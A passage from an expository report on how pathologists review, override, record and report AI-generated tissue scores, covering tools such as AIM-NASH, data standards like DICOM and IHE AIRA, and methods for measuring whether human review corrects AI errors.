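However, the analysis doesn't measure the effect of one-point differences, because the rule counts them as acceptances. To test this, the trial would have to record the pathologist's own score every time, even when it is within the tolerance. The company could then recalculate the results with those scores too. For fibrosis, this would probably be more informative than the analysis the agency suggested, since it would cover many more patients.

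### The FDA's terms

The FDA also qualified AIM-NASH for MASH trials. According to its announcement, pathologists must review the whole-slide image and the tool's outputs before they accept or reject the scores. The announcement does not mention a one-point tolerance or a second pathologist, so a trial team should check the detailed terms of the US qualification before writing its protocol rather than assume that the FDA also requires the rule accepted in Europe.

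According to PathAI, a drug company can use AIM-NASH within its qualified context of use in applications to the FDA without resubmitting the evidence for the tool. PathAI also says that the US version allows a single pathologist to assess the biopsies, and that the tool is not for diagnostic procedures. The rules for AIM-NASH therefore do not limit what a pathologist may override in an ordinary patient's report.

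According to PathAI's announcement, AIM-NASH is as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. The FDA makes the more modest claim that pathologists using the tool agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. The FDA's claim gives less reason to restrict overrides, because it implies that pathologists agree with the consensus about as well without the tool as with it.

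### Using a gap to prompt a second look

A disagreement with the software can go back to the same pathologist, as it did in the angiosarcoma study by Reith and colleagues. Three pathologists each independently estimated the PD-L1 tumour score for 63 patients, making 189 assessments. If an estimate differed from the software's by more than 10 percentage points, the researchers asked that pathologist to look again. This happened for 33 of the 189 assessments (17%), and the pathologists changed 27 of them.

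That is a high rate of change compared with the iSight study of protein staining, where pathologists adopted the software's label in at most 34% of disagreements. However, the studies counted different things, since Reith and colleagues asked only about large gaps, and a pathologist could change an estimate without adopting the software's figure.

The changes may well be improvements, as the study describes them, since pathologists don't have time to assess every tumour cell and a second look can catch a poor estimate. But pathologists who are asked to re-read a case also learn that the software strongly disagreed with them, which puts pressure on them to change their estimate. They did not re-read a comparison group of cases without large gaps between their estimates and the software's, so there is no way to tell how many estimates would have changed anyway.

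Reith and colleagues used only the pathologists' initial scores to measure the software's accuracy, so revisions prompted by its output could not inflate the result.

A weakness of the fixed 10-point threshold is that it ignores the boundaries between the study's patient groups. The study grouped patients by PD-L1 score into those below 1%, those between 1% and 50%, and those at 50% or more.

| Pathologist | Software | Gap | Re-read? | Different group? |
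|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 8 points | No | Yes |
| 45% | 54% | 9 points | No | Yes |
| 65% | 80% | 15 points | Yes | No |

The first row is the most worrying for this cancer, because 48 of the 63 patients were below 1%. For those patients, the software's score could be several points too high, or the pathologist could have missed a small positive area, and neither error would trigger a re-read. If treatment depends on these groups, the laboratory should ask for a re-read whenever the two scores fall on different sides of a boundary, and keep the 10-point trigger for large gaps within a group. Scores of 0.9% and 1.1% would then also trigger a re-read, so the boundary rule may need a small minimum gap.

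This approach is cheaper than the AIM-NASH rule because it does not need a second pathologist, and it leaves the first pathologist free to change or keep the score. However, it offers less protection. A pathologist who misunderstands how to count a certain type of cell will probably repeat the mistake on the second look, so a re-read by the same person is best for catching slips. A second pathologist is better at catching habitual mistakes.

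### Scores that nobody can check by eye

All of these rules depend on the pathologist being able to produce their own score to compare with the software's, but pathologists cannot do this for some newer tools.

For example, ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2025, might put a patient's ten-year risk of cancer spread at 12%. A pathologist would find nothing on the slide to justify correcting that to 8%. The patient's outcome after ten years wouldn't show whether the estimate was right either, because at a 12% risk the cancer may or may not spread. Only outcomes from many patients can show whether the estimates are accurate.

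A pathologist can override such a score by withholding it if the slide is poor, the image belongs to another patient or the software was not designed for that tissue. The pathologist can also run the software on a better slide, but should not replace the percentage. A pathologist who thinks the estimate doesn't fit the tumour's grade can say so in the report, and the patient's doctor can give the estimate less weight when choosing a treatment.

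Roche's TROP2 assay is a different case, because a pathologist can see the stain but cannot measure it precisely enough. TROP2 is a protein found on many cancer cells and the target of the lung cancer drug Datroway. The software measures how much of the stain in each cell is on the outer membrane:

membrane ratio = membrane staining ÷ (membrane staining + staining inside the cell)

In AstraZeneca's analysis of the lung cancer trial TROPION-Lung01, a tumour was positive if at least 75% of its cancer cells had a ratio of membrane stain to total stain of 0.56 or lower. A cell with 30 units of stain on the membrane and 30 inside has a ratio of 0.50, so it would count towards a positive result. A cell with 36 units on the membrane and 24 inside has the same total but a ratio of 0.60, so it would not. Nobody could reliably make that distinction by eye for thousands of cells.

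Overriding this score by eye is even riskier because a positive cell has a smaller share of its stain on the membrane than a negative one. With most stains of this kind, including HER2, pathologists learn that a darker membrane means a higher score, so a pathologist who relied on that habit could change a correct result to a wrong one.

The pathologist can still check many things, including whether the control tissue stained properly, whether the software outlined the cells correctly and whether it counted only cancer cells. If any of these checks fails, the pathologist can exclude the faulty area and recompute the score, or reject the result and ask for a new stain.

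Roche announced in April 2025 that the FDA had granted the assay breakthrough device designation. The designation offers a company faster review and more contact with the agency, but it does not authorize sale of the product or include approved instructions for use. Laboratories therefore cannot treat it as guidance on how a pathologist should review the result.

Before a laboratory starts using any tool, it should decide which scores its pathologists may replace and which they may only recompute or withhold. The viewer can enforce this by letting pathologists enter their own score only where a person could produce one. Without that limit, someone will eventually enter a guess for a ten-year risk, and it will appear in the report as a pathologist's finding.

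## Recording and reporting who produced each score

Labels in the viewer help only while someone has the case open. After sign-out, the score goes to the laboratory's database, the hospital record, the treating doctor and often the patient. Unless its source is recorded with it, later readers cannot tell whether a person or a program produced it.

### What to store

For every score, the laboratory should keep these items together.

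| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| Original AI score, unaltered | Shows what the software produced |
| Pathologist's own score, if they gave one | Shows whether the two differed |
| Final score | Shows what the doctor or trial acted on |
| Product, version, image and any excluded tissue | Lets someone repeat the calculation |
| Reviewer's name | Shows who took responsibility |
| Times of the AI run, the first display of its score, the pathologist's decision and sign-out | Shows whether an "independent" read really came first |
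| Decision, with the reason for any override | Separates a blurred slide from a difference of opinion |

If the software calculates a continuous value before assigning a grade, as AIM-NASH does, that value is worth keeping too. Overriding a steatosis score of 1.95 is much less surprising than overriding one of 1.5, but both scores appear as grade 1.

Many databases have only one field for each score, and the pathologist edits it when the software is wrong. The laboratory reports HER2 1+ in all four invented cases below.

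| Case | Independent read | AI score | Final score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1+ | 1+ | 1+ | The two agreed |
| B | 1+ | 0 | 1+ | The pathologist overrode the software |
| C | 0 | 1+ | 1+ | The pathologist switched to the AI score |
| D | None | 1+ | 1+ | The pathologist accepted the AI score |

A single field would contain "1+" four times. The laboratory could not work out that pathologists overrode one score in four, and the software's low score in case B would be lost. If the manufacturer then announced that this version of the software scores faint staining too high, the laboratory would need to recheck cases C and D first, because their final scores match the software's, but it could not identify them.

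Staff can sometimes recover old values from the database's system logs, but that is slow, and the logs may not last. The EU AI Act will only require laboratories to keep the logs they control for six months. US laboratories must keep pathology reports for ten years, and it makes sense to keep the scores behind a report for as long as the report. Corrections should be new entries that leave the earlier ones in place.

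### DICOM structured reports

DICOM is the standard format for medical images and related documents. One type of document, the structured report, stores findings as coded entries that a computer can search.

Each structured report in DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2026) has a verification flag. "Unverified" means that nobody has attested to the content, and "verified" means that a named person is accountable for it. A verified report must include that person's name and organisation and the time of verification. The author is a separate entry and can be a person or a device. In one example, a computer-aided detection device writes a document, a technologist attests to it and a physician verifies it. A pathologist who accepts an AI score is in much the same position as that physician.

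DICOM makes the author entry optional. If the entry names a device, the manufacturer and model are required, but the software version is optional. A valid report could therefore show that AIM-NASH produced a fibrosis stage without showing whether version 1.3.1 or 1.5 was used. Laboratories should ask their suppliers to record both the author and the software version.

The flag also applies to the whole document. If a report contains four liver scores and the pathologist changed one, "verified" shows that the pathologist accepts all four but not which one they changed. To find out, someone has to compare the report with the original AI document. DICOM helps by requiring a report that reuses content from an earlier document to link to it. The link can include a digital signature or checksum, which reveals whether anyone has altered the original.

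### IHE's profile for assessing AI results

Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) publishes "profiles", which are instructions for using existing standards to do a particular job. Its *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) is a profile for recording a reviewer's decision on each AI result.

Suppose the software's document contains steatosis 2, inflammation 1 and ballooning 0. The pathologist accepts the steatosis grade, changes ballooning to 2, and rejects the inflammation grade because the patient seems to have viral hepatitis. Under AIRA, the system then does three things:

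1. It creates a new document containing steatosis 2 and ballooning 2.
2. It creates a status document that marks steatosis "accepted", ballooning "modified" and inflammation "rejected".
3. It issues a rejection note, which tells the archive to hide the software's original document from ordinary users.

Staff with special access can still open the original for quality checks. Other possible statuses are "added" (for something the software missed), "unassessed" and "unable to assess".

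This preserves far more than a single field would, but the status document has no entry for why a score was rejected. A score rejected for blur therefore looks the same as one rejected because the software counted the wrong cells. IHE also lists as an open question whether to record how serious an error was.

There is also no entry for the pathologist's own score when they accept the software's. Under the one-point rule for AIM-NASH, if the software scored fibrosis as stage 1 and the pathologist read it as stage 2, AIRA would store "accepted". The pathologist's score would be lost unless the trial stored it elsewhere.

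A replaced score can also be attributed to the wrong source. The new document copies the manufacturer, model and software version from the original, even when the pathologist has changed the score. A program that reads the new document but not the status document could therefore show the pathologist's ballooning grade as the software's.

The profile describes two ways of using these statuses, one for writing reports and one for monitoring performance. In the monitoring version, any finding that nobody marks as wrong counts as accepted. That saves work, but it doesn't distinguish a score the pathologist agreed with from one they never looked at. A laboratory would do better to leave each score "unassessed" until someone makes a decision.

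If the software delivers all its scores in one PDF or screenshot, the reviewer can only accept or reject the file as a whole, and cannot record that they accepted three liver scores and rejected the fourth.

### HL7's label for AI-generated content

Hospitals exchange much of their other data in formats from the standards body HL7. Its newer format, FHIR, divides a health record into units called resources, such as a single observation or a diagnostic report. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a draft guide to marking the resources that AI has influenced.

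The HL7 guide labels AI involvement at two levels. Every resource that AI produced or changed, even in part, must carry the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). An additional label can mark the specific entry concerned, such as the HER2 score in a longer report. HL7 made the resource label compulsory after an earlier draft went to ballot.

The code shows that AI was involved, but not whether a clinician reviewed the output or how much of it came from AI. A pathologist who sees an AI score of 0 and enters 1+ has arguably been influenced by AI too, so accepted and replaced scores could carry the same label.

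The second level, provenance, can distinguish them. A provenance record can name the software as author and the pathologist as verifier, and can include the product, version, time and input data. But provenance is optional, and HL7 warns that a missing record does not mean AI was not involved. A laboratory that adopts the guide for AI scores should therefore require provenance records in its own rules.

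### Whether pathology systems use these standards

DICOM's structured reports are an established part of the standard, but AIRA and the HL7 guide are not settled. AIRA has been in trial implementation since June 2025, so testing may still change it. The HL7 guide's current text is a working build that changes regularly, and according to the ballot version, HL7 had not yet published an official version.

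AIRA also comes from radiology. Kämmerer (2025) traces it to a four-day test event in Trieste in 2024, where nine organisations tried out AI for reporting chest and head scans and found they had no standard way to pass on a reviewer's assessment. AIRA covers only results in DICOM format, while many slide scanners save images in the manufacturer's own format. Progress may be slow, since an older IHE profile for the AI results themselves was still not listed as final in IHE's tracking sheet in early 2026. Thirteen vendors had tested that profile between 2022 and 2025. IHE has planned another profile, for imaging reports, that does include pathology, with testing expected in 2026.

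Pathology companies are testing DICOM. *Gestalt demonstrates advanced interoperability at connectathon* (CAP TODAY, 2025), a company announcement, describes an event where more than 30 organisations tried to exchange slide images and AI annotations. Gestalt's viewer displayed images from eight of nine scanner types. This is encouraging for images, but there is no published evidence that any pathology laboratory uses AIRA or the HL7 label in routine work.

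Ordinary practice is much cruder, judging from a discussion in CAP TODAY's *Anatomic and clinical pathology reporting* (2024). Alexis Carter, a pathologist in Atlanta, said that pathology systems can often accept an outside laboratory's result only as a PDF or scan. Ross Simpson, a pathologist in Minnesota, receives results used in breast cancer staging as PDFs, and anyone copying a number from one can mistype it. An AI score that arrives this way loses any coded label when someone retypes it.

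A laboratory doesn't have to wait for the standards, because an ordinary database table can hold everything in the list above. The laboratory should use the standards' terms where they fit, so that it can export the records later. It should also ask suppliers to provide scores as separate data fields.

### What automatic release in other laboratories shows

Other parts of the laboratory already release results that nobody has looked at. For example, a blood analyser measures sodium and a program checks the value against a set of rules. Normal results go straight to the doctor, and staff see only the results that fail a rule.

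ISO 15189 allows a laboratory to release results automatically if it defines and validates the rules for doing so beforehand, checks them again after relevant system changes, and can suspend automatic release quickly. When the program holds a result for review, the laboratory should be able to identify who reviewed it and when.

The practice can work on a large scale. *Development and implementation of an LIS based validation system for autoverification* describes a laboratory system that has released over 3.5 million reports since 2019 without a clinical complaint. The lack of complaints is limited evidence, because doctors complain only about errors they notice. In the same study, setting up 65 rules for hepatitis B tests and validating them through to the automatic release of 3,000 reports took 275 hours, even with a method designed to save time.

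AI scores on tissue are harder to check by rule than sodium results. The 2012 edition of ISO 15189 required laboratories to consider quality control, previous results and clinical information when reviewing results before release (Çubukçu, 2021). A laboratory can regularly test a sodium analyser with a sample of known concentration, and many patients have an earlier sodium result for comparison. Control tissue on a HER2 slide shows that the stain worked, but not that the software counted cancer cells instead of benign ones, and a patient having a first biopsy has no earlier score.

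The 2022 edition leaves more of the detail to laboratories because one aim of the revision was to remove requirements that were unintentionally prescriptive, according to Linko, Boursier and colleagues (2025). In the US, a qualified person must still sign the tissue report.

The precedent is more useful for record-keeping. If a rule releases a result, the record should name the rule and leave the reviewer field empty. If an AI score reaches a trial database before review, the record should likewise name the AI and leave that field empty. A program that fills in the duty pathologist's name by default creates a false record of human review.

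### Naming the software in the report

Rules on the wording of reports are general. ISO 15189 requires a report to identify the examination method where relevant, and the laboratory must be able to say who reviewed the result and authorised its release. It seems reasonable to treat software that produces a score as part of the method, because a different product might give a different score, as the HER2 models that McKelvey and colleagues compared often did.

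The 2025 checklist changes that the College of American Pathologists has described do not require a report to name an algorithm. The college's template for breast cancer biomarkers has a place to record whether the laboratory used image analysis and, if so, which method. A laboratory that fills this in should also record the algorithm's version and whether the pathologist accepted the score, since "image analysis performed" would be true either way.

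These invented lines show how a report could word the three outcomes. "ExampleScore" is not a real product.

| Decision | Report line |
|---|---|
| Accepted | HER2: 1+. ExampleScore 2.1 calculated this score by image analysis. Dr A. Reed checked it against the slide and accepted it. |
| Replaced | HER2: 1+. Dr A. Reed assigned this score from the slide. It replaces a score from ExampleScore 2.1, which had counted benign glands as cancer. |
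| Rejected, no score | HER2: not evaluable. The section contains too little invasive cancer to score. Dr A. Reed rejected the result from ExampleScore 2.1 and has requested a new section. |

Each line starts with the result because the treating doctor is looking for it. The phrase "AI-assisted" does not appear because it would fit the first two lines equally well, so the doctor could not tell from it who chose the score.

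The explanation of who produced a score needs to stay attached to the score. Carter worries that health information exchanges break up reports and display the pieces in ways that doctors misread. Simpson's group deals with a similar problem by placing comments in the diagnosis field, so that they stay with the diagnosis. An AI note in a footer would be more easily separated from the score.

The reporting system should generate these lines from the stored decision. If "checked it against the slide" is standard text in every report, it will also appear in reports where nobody made that check.

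### Whether to print an overridden score

The second and third sample lines show that the pathologist rejected an AI score but omit the score itself. Some laboratories may prefer to print the score, and others may prefer not to mention the software in the report.

The best reason to print an overridden AI score is that the software may have been right. Pathologists and algorithms disagree most on the lower HER2 categories, and an oncologist who sees an AI score of 0 beside a pathologist's 1+ would know that the case is borderline. Omitting the AI score could also damage trust. US patients can now read their reports almost as soon as the pathologist signs them, and a patient who later finds an unmentioned AI score in the full record may think the laboratory hid it.

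But if a report shows a second score, a busy doctor could act on the wrong one or choose the one that qualifies the patient for a drug. The doctor usually has no access to the slide and so cannot judge which score is better. A program extracting data from the report could also take the wrong score by accident. AIRA hides rejected results from clinical users to prevent accidental use.

Many overridden scores also contain no useful information. If the software counted immune cells as tumour, its PD-L1 percentage for the tumour is invalid, and printing it would wrongly suggest that the pathologist is unsure.

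What is reported should therefore depend on the reason for the override. When the software analysed the wrong tissue or a poor image, its score should stay in the record, and the report should mention only that the pathologist rejected it. When the software analysed the right tissue and the two scores fall on either side of a treatment boundary, the doctor needs to know that the result is uncertain. The laboratory should first ask a second pathologist to review the case. If the doubt remains, the report can explain it in a comment, such as "This tumour is close to the boundary between 0 and 1+. Image-analysis software scored it 0." The HER2 field should still contain only the final score.

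This is a judgement, since nobody appears to have tested how treating doctors respond to such reports. A laboratory could test this cheaply by showing oncologists invented reports with and without the overridden score and asking which treatment they would choose. In the meantime, it should write down its policy before using the software, so that pathologists don't decide case by case whether to mention a disagreement that might embarrass them.

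Drug trials can avoid most of the problem by storing the AI score, the pathologist's score and the score used in the analysis in separate database columns. The sponsor needs all three for the sensitivity analyses that the European Medicines Agency advises.

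## Measuring whether pathologist review corrects AI errors

A laboratory that stores every AI score, decision and final score can easily calculate its override rate, the share of reviewed AI scores that pathologists override. But this rate doesn't measure how well the review works. Pathologists may override only 1% of scores because the AI is excellent, or because they accept a poor AI's scores without checking them carefully.

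### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose software scores 1,000 slides and gets 80 wrong. Pathologists override 50 of the scores. In 40 cases they correct an error, and in the other 10 they replace a correct score with a wrong one. The number of errors left is:

errors after review = errors before − errors corrected + correct scores spoiled = 80 − 40 + 10 = 50

In laboratory A in the table below, review cut the error rate from 8% to 5%. The other three laboratories also have an override rate of 5%, but very different results.

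| Laboratory | Wrong AI scores | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct scores spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 110 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Laboratory B's pathologists achieved nothing on balance, and laboratory C's made the results worse. (The table leaves out overrides that swap one wrong grade for another, which add to the override rate without changing the number of errors.)

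Three other figures describe laboratory A's review better. Its pathologists corrected 40 of the 80 errors (50%), were right in 40 of their 50 overrides (80%) and made 10 of the 920 correct scores wrong (1.1%). Calculating any of these figures requires a reference standard, which routine records don't contain.

The same reviewers can also reduce errors with one tool and add them with another. If laboratory A bought software that got only 10 scores in 1,000 wrong, and its pathologists still caught half the errors and changed 1.1% of the correct scores to wrong ones, they would fix 5 errors and create about 11, raising the total from 10 to about 16. As software improves, pathologists need to be more certain before they override it.

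### The AIM-NASH clinical validation

PathAI's main study of its liver-scoring tool compared the algorithm's scores, with and without pathologist review, against a reference standard. A journal version appeared as *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024), and the European Medicines Agency published the detailed results used here.

PathAI enrolled 1,501 cases from three completed drug trials: 694 from the phase 3 REGENERATE trial of obeticholic acid, 284 from a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin in patients with cirrhosis, and 523 from a phase 2 trial of semaglutide in patients without cirrhosis. The cases included biopsies from patients who failed screening as well as from those who entered the trials. Few cases had mild disease, and only 0.9% had fibrosis stage 0.

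Panels of two expert liver pathologists set the reference standard, and a third broke ties. Eight pathologists scored slides without the software, giving each case at least three unassisted reads. Six pathologists reviewed the AI scores, and each case received one final assisted score. The company mainly aimed to show that assisted reads were non-inferior to unassisted ones, meaning that their weighted kappa against the reference standard was at most 0.1 lower.

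| Feature | Unassisted pathologists | Algorithm alone | Algorithm with review | Change with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 | +0.002 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 | +0.003 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 | +0.001 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 | +0.017 |

Assisted reads met the target for all four features. Their clear advantage on inflammation and ballooning remained even when PathAI filled in missing scores in the way least favourable to its tool. Differences between the two groups of pathologists don't seem to explain the inflammation result, because when the same pathologist read the same slide with and without assistance, agreement on inflammation was also higher with it.

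Drug trials often depend on combinations or ranges of these scores. The next table shows agreement with the reference standard on six such questions.

| Question | Unassisted pathologists | Algorithm with review |
|---|---|---|
| Is fibrosis at stage 0 or 1? | 0.539 | 0.497 |
| Is fibrosis at stage 2 or 3? | 0.523 | 0.565 |
| Is fibrosis at stage 4? | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| Is the activity score at least 4? | 0.577 | 0.674 |
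| Is it at least 4, with at least 1 point for each feature? | 0.512 | 0.632 |
| Has the steatohepatitis resolved? | 0.370 | 0.532 |

The results were good except in early fibrosis, where assisted reads were 0.042 lower (95% confidence interval, 0.129 lower to 0.036 higher). The study therefore could not rule out a loss of more than 0.1.

A single unassisted pathologist is also a weaker comparator than the panel that AIM-NASH is meant to replace. PathAI separately combined the three unassisted reads into a panel score, using the majority score or, if all three differed, the middle one. This panel agreed with the reference standard slightly better than the assisted pathologists did, though the difference was within the 0.1 margin.

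### What review added to AIM-NASH

The algorithm produced nearly all of the improvement in kappa over unassisted reading, and review added almost none. However, reviewers could change little, because the one-point tolerance kept the AI score in the 15–22% of cases where they disagreed with it by one stage. Two-stage disagreements occurred in only 0.27% of cases for steatosis (about 4 cases) and 1.83% for fibrosis (about 26).

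By a rough calculation, those rejections could have raised kappa only slightly. Assuming that chance alone would produce an average difference of about one fibrosis stage, if all 26 rejected scores were wrong by two stages and the reviewers corrected every one, the average difference would fall by 26 × 2 ÷ 1,429, or 0.036 of a stage, and kappa would rise by about 0.04. For steatosis, reviewers could have raised kappa by at most about 0.005. The observed gains of 0.017 for fibrosis and 0.002 for steatosis are therefore compatible with fairly good decisions about very few cases.

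Even the fibrosis gain may not come from better staging. The kappa for the algorithm alone covers 1,452 cases and the kappa with review covers 1,429, partly because pathologists judged some slides impossible to score. If the algorithm tended to be wrong on those slides, leaving them out would raise kappa without anyone correcting a stage. Removing unusable slides is a benefit of review, but a different one from correcting errors. The agency's tables also compare each method only with unassisted reading, so they don't show whether the 0.017 gain is more than chance.

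The assisted pathologists reached near-perfect agreement on the other three features as well as on ballooning. The ranges below are weighted kappas between pairs of pathologists on the same 79 slides (74 for fibrosis).

| Feature | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.96 to 1 |
| Lobular inflammation | −0.05 to 0.47 | 1 for every pair |
| Ballooning | 0.28 to 0.45 | 0.97 to 1 |
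| Fibrosis | 0.09 to 0.74 | 0.91 to 1 |

The most likely reason is that the tolerance left most of the AI's scores unchanged. That consistency may well be desirable in a trial, but it is not evidence that several experts independently confirmed each score.

None of this shows that the reviewers failed to notice errors, and some of their one-stage disagreements were probably correct. The agency reports how often these disagreements occurred, but not how often the pathologist's score matched the reference standard when they did. Suppose there were 200 of them for fibrosis, with the pathologist right in 120, the software right in 60 and neither right in 20. Allowing pathologists to override by one stage would then have removed 60 errors on balance. If the software had been right in 120 and the pathologist in 60, those overrides would have added 60 errors on balance, which the tolerance would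 have prevented. PathAI could settle much of the argument about its rule by publishing this breakdown, if it recorded the pathologists' own scores.

Kappa also doesn't measure some of the benefits of review. A pathologist who notices viral hepatitis in a biopsy may keep an unsuitable patient out of a trial without changing any of the four scores.

The agency also looked at five completed drug trials that PathAI had rescored with AIM-NASH. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the activity score improved by at least two points in 41% of treated patients and 19% of those on placebo by AIM-NASH scoring, compared with 56% and 26% by the central pathologist's scoring. Both methods detected a benefit from the drug. But no pathologist reviewed the AI scores in any of these reanalyses, so they support the algorithm but don't show whether pathologist review corrects its errors.

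### Accepted scores in a 2024 Ki-67 study

An older study of a simpler tool shows how little we can learn from a high acceptance rate. *Improving the accuracy of reporting Ki-67 IHC by using an AI tool* (Saraf, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used slides from 88 sarcomas, cancers of bone and soft tissue, collected at Singapore General Hospital. Annotators marked five regions on each slide. Three pathologists estimated the percentage of Ki-67-positive nuclei in all 440 regions by eye, then again at least two weeks later with the software's percentage and outlines on screen.

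The software used traditional image processing rather than a trained neural network. It separated nuclei from the background by how darkly they stained, split touching nuclei by shape, and counted a nucleus as positive if it contained enough brown stain. It could not distinguish tumour from normal tissue or inflammation, so people had to draw the regions. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often pathologists accept scores from current software.

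On average, the pathologists accepted the AI score in 93.5% of regions. When they rejected it, the main reason was that the software had counted specks of background debris as positive nuclei. This is evidence that reviewers can catch a specific, visible error. But nobody counted how many regions contained miscounted debris, so the study cannot show what share of these errors the pathologists caught.

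Accepting an AI score also did not mean that a pathologist would have given the same score independently. Saraf and colleagues measured the typical gap between two sets of scores using root mean squared error, which gives large gaps extra weight. The first column below compares the pathologists' unaided scores with the AI scores, and the second compares their assisted scores with the AI scores.

| Pathologist | Gap from AI when unaided (percentage points) | Gap from AI when assisted (percentage points) |
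|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 3.1 |

All three pathologists ended up with scores close to the software's, including the two who had started far from it. The average gap between pathologists fell 82%, from 14.1 to 2.5 points.

The largest single change was by pathologist 3, who scored one region at 65% unaided and 7.5% after seeing the AI output. The AI output may have helped the pathologist correct a mistake, or the pathologist may have deferred to a wrong AI score. Counting the nuclei in that region by hand would have shown which explanation was right.

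The study measured agreement, not accuracy, despite its title. The researchers did not retrieve the original Ki-67 scores or set a reference standard. Six of the 14 authors worked for Qritive, the company whose software they tested.

### Whether greater agreement means greater accuracy

Pathologists can agree with each other more often while becoming less accurate. Suppose two pathologists score ten slides and each gets two wrong, with no overlap. They agree on six slides, and each is 80% accurate. If both then copy the answers of software that gets three of the ten wrong, they agree on all ten slides but are only 70% accurate.

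The 2026 study *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* has results that could fit this pattern. Two breast pathologists and three medical students scored 50 cancers without AI, then again four weeks later with software from Indica Labs. They assessed HER2, Ki-67 and the two hormone receptors that help doctors decide whether to use hormone-blocking drugs. The table shows the agreement within each group, measured by kappa, and how often the software's category differed from that in the patient's original report.

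| Marker | Pathologists: without AI → with AI | Students: without AI → with AI | Software differed from original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor | 0.94 → 1.00 | 0.64 → 0.80 | 3 of 50 |
| Progesterone receptor | 0.33 → 0.89 | 0.17 → 0.81 | 5 of 50 |
| Ki-67 | 0.58 → 1.00 | 0.18 → 0.92 | 11 of 50 |
| HER2 | 0.46 → 1.00 | 0.44 → 0.78 | 7 of 49 |

The students' results are the best reason not to treat agreement as a sign of good review. Their only pathology training was a two-hour session and a written guide, yet with AI they agreed on Ki-67 far better than the pathologists had without it. This was probably because they were all looking at the same number, not because two hours of teaching had made them better than specialists at judging the stain.

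With AI, the two pathologists agreed on the Ki-67 category of every case, but the software's category differed from the original report in 11 of the 50 cases. If both pathologists followed the software in those 11, they may have corrected mistakes in the original reports or both made the same new ones. Two pathologists had signed each original report, so it deserves some weight, but nobody re-examined those scores for the study. Many of the Ki-67 differences were near the 15% cut-off, where a small change in the count changes the category.

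The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out anchoring. Some of them work for Indica Labs. All participants used the software in the second round, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. Testing for extra gene copies could have provided some outside evidence on the HER2 2+ cases, but the study did not do this systematically.

Agreement between pathologists still has some value. If two pathologists give the same slide different HER2 categories, at least one is wrong, and the patient's treatment may depend on who read it. Software that removes this disagreement helps patients if its scores are at least as accurate as the pathologists'. Rosbach and colleagues saw automation bias in 7% of assisted estimates, which is a reason to check accuracy separately from agreement.

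### Interpreting override rates from routine work

The acceptance figures above come from studies in which pathologists knew that researchers would compare their scores. The pathologists may have checked more carefully than they would in routine work with a full caseload, so a laboratory should not take the 6.5% of regions rejected in the Ki-67 study as a normal override rate.

The rate also depends on what counts as an override. Under PathAI's rule, pathologists rejected fewer than 2% of AIM-NASH's scores for being too far from their own. If every one-stage disagreement had counted, their override rates would have been roughly 15–24%. Laboratories can therefore compare rates only if they use the same tool and definition and see a similar mix of cases.

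A change in the override rate over time within one laboratory is more informative, but a fall could mean either that pathologists increasingly trust a good tool or that they are checking less carefully. The same ambiguity applies to the radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed.

Extreme override rates are still worth investigating. For example, one pathologist may never override a tool that colleagues override in 6% of similar cases, though the colleagues could be the ones making mistakes. Two tests can show more reliably whether review corrects the tool's errors.

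### Blind re-reading of accepted cases

In a blind re-read, a second pathologist scores a case without seeing the AI score, the overlays or the first pathologist's decision. The laboratory draws cases at random from those where the first pathologist accepted the AI score, because these may contain errors that nobody noticed. It should also include overridden cases, so that the second pathologist cannot guess whether the first accepted the score.

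In laboratory A, pathologists accepted 950 scores and overrode 50. Suppose the laboratory re-reads one in five accepted scores and every overridden score, and that the re-reads are always right.

| Decision | Scores | Re-read | Wrong final scores found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 950 | 190 | 8 | 40 |
| Overridden | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The laboratory can now estimate that 50 errors remain. Since the re-reads also show that 40 of the overrides were correct, it can work out that the software originally made about 80 errors. It has estimated all the figures in the example with 240 re-reads instead of 1,000.

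Whether review helped on balance depends only on the overrides, because accepting a score leaves the number of errors unchanged. A laboratory with very little time could therefore re-read just the 50 overrides and learn that its pathologists removed 30 more errors than they added. It would also have to re-read accepted cases to find out how many errors the pathologists missed.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Finding 8 errors in 190 cases is compatible with about 20 to 77 errors among the 950. Even if the laboratory found no errors in the 190 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

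A larger problem is that the second pathologist also makes mistakes. If they wrongly disagree with just 5% of correct scores, the 190 re-reads will produce about nine false alarms, slightly more than the number of real errors. There would be far more false alarms for lobular inflammation, where pathologists agree poorly. The laboratory therefore needs other pathologists to adjudicate the differences without knowing the source of each score. Where a more objective test exists, such as a count of HER2 gene copies, the laboratory can use that instead.

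PathAI's monitoring plan for AIM-NASH uses a similar method. The company intends to collect cases from trials and compare the AI scores with consensus scores. It plans to include extra cases at fibrosis stages 0 and 1 and inflammation grade 0, which were scarce in its earlier data. To measure the effect of pathologist review as well as the software's performance, it would also have to compare the final scores with the consensus.

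Blind re-reading involves no deception, but it still raises an ethical problem because some re-reads will reveal that a patient's signed report is wrong, possibly after treatment has begun. The laboratory must then correct the report and tell the treating doctor, so it should start re-reading only if pathologists are available to settle differences quickly. Re-reading before sign-out would protect those patients better but delay their results. In a drug trial, the second pathologist should not know which treatment the patient received or whether the biopsy was taken before or after it.

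### Inserting cases with known wrong scores

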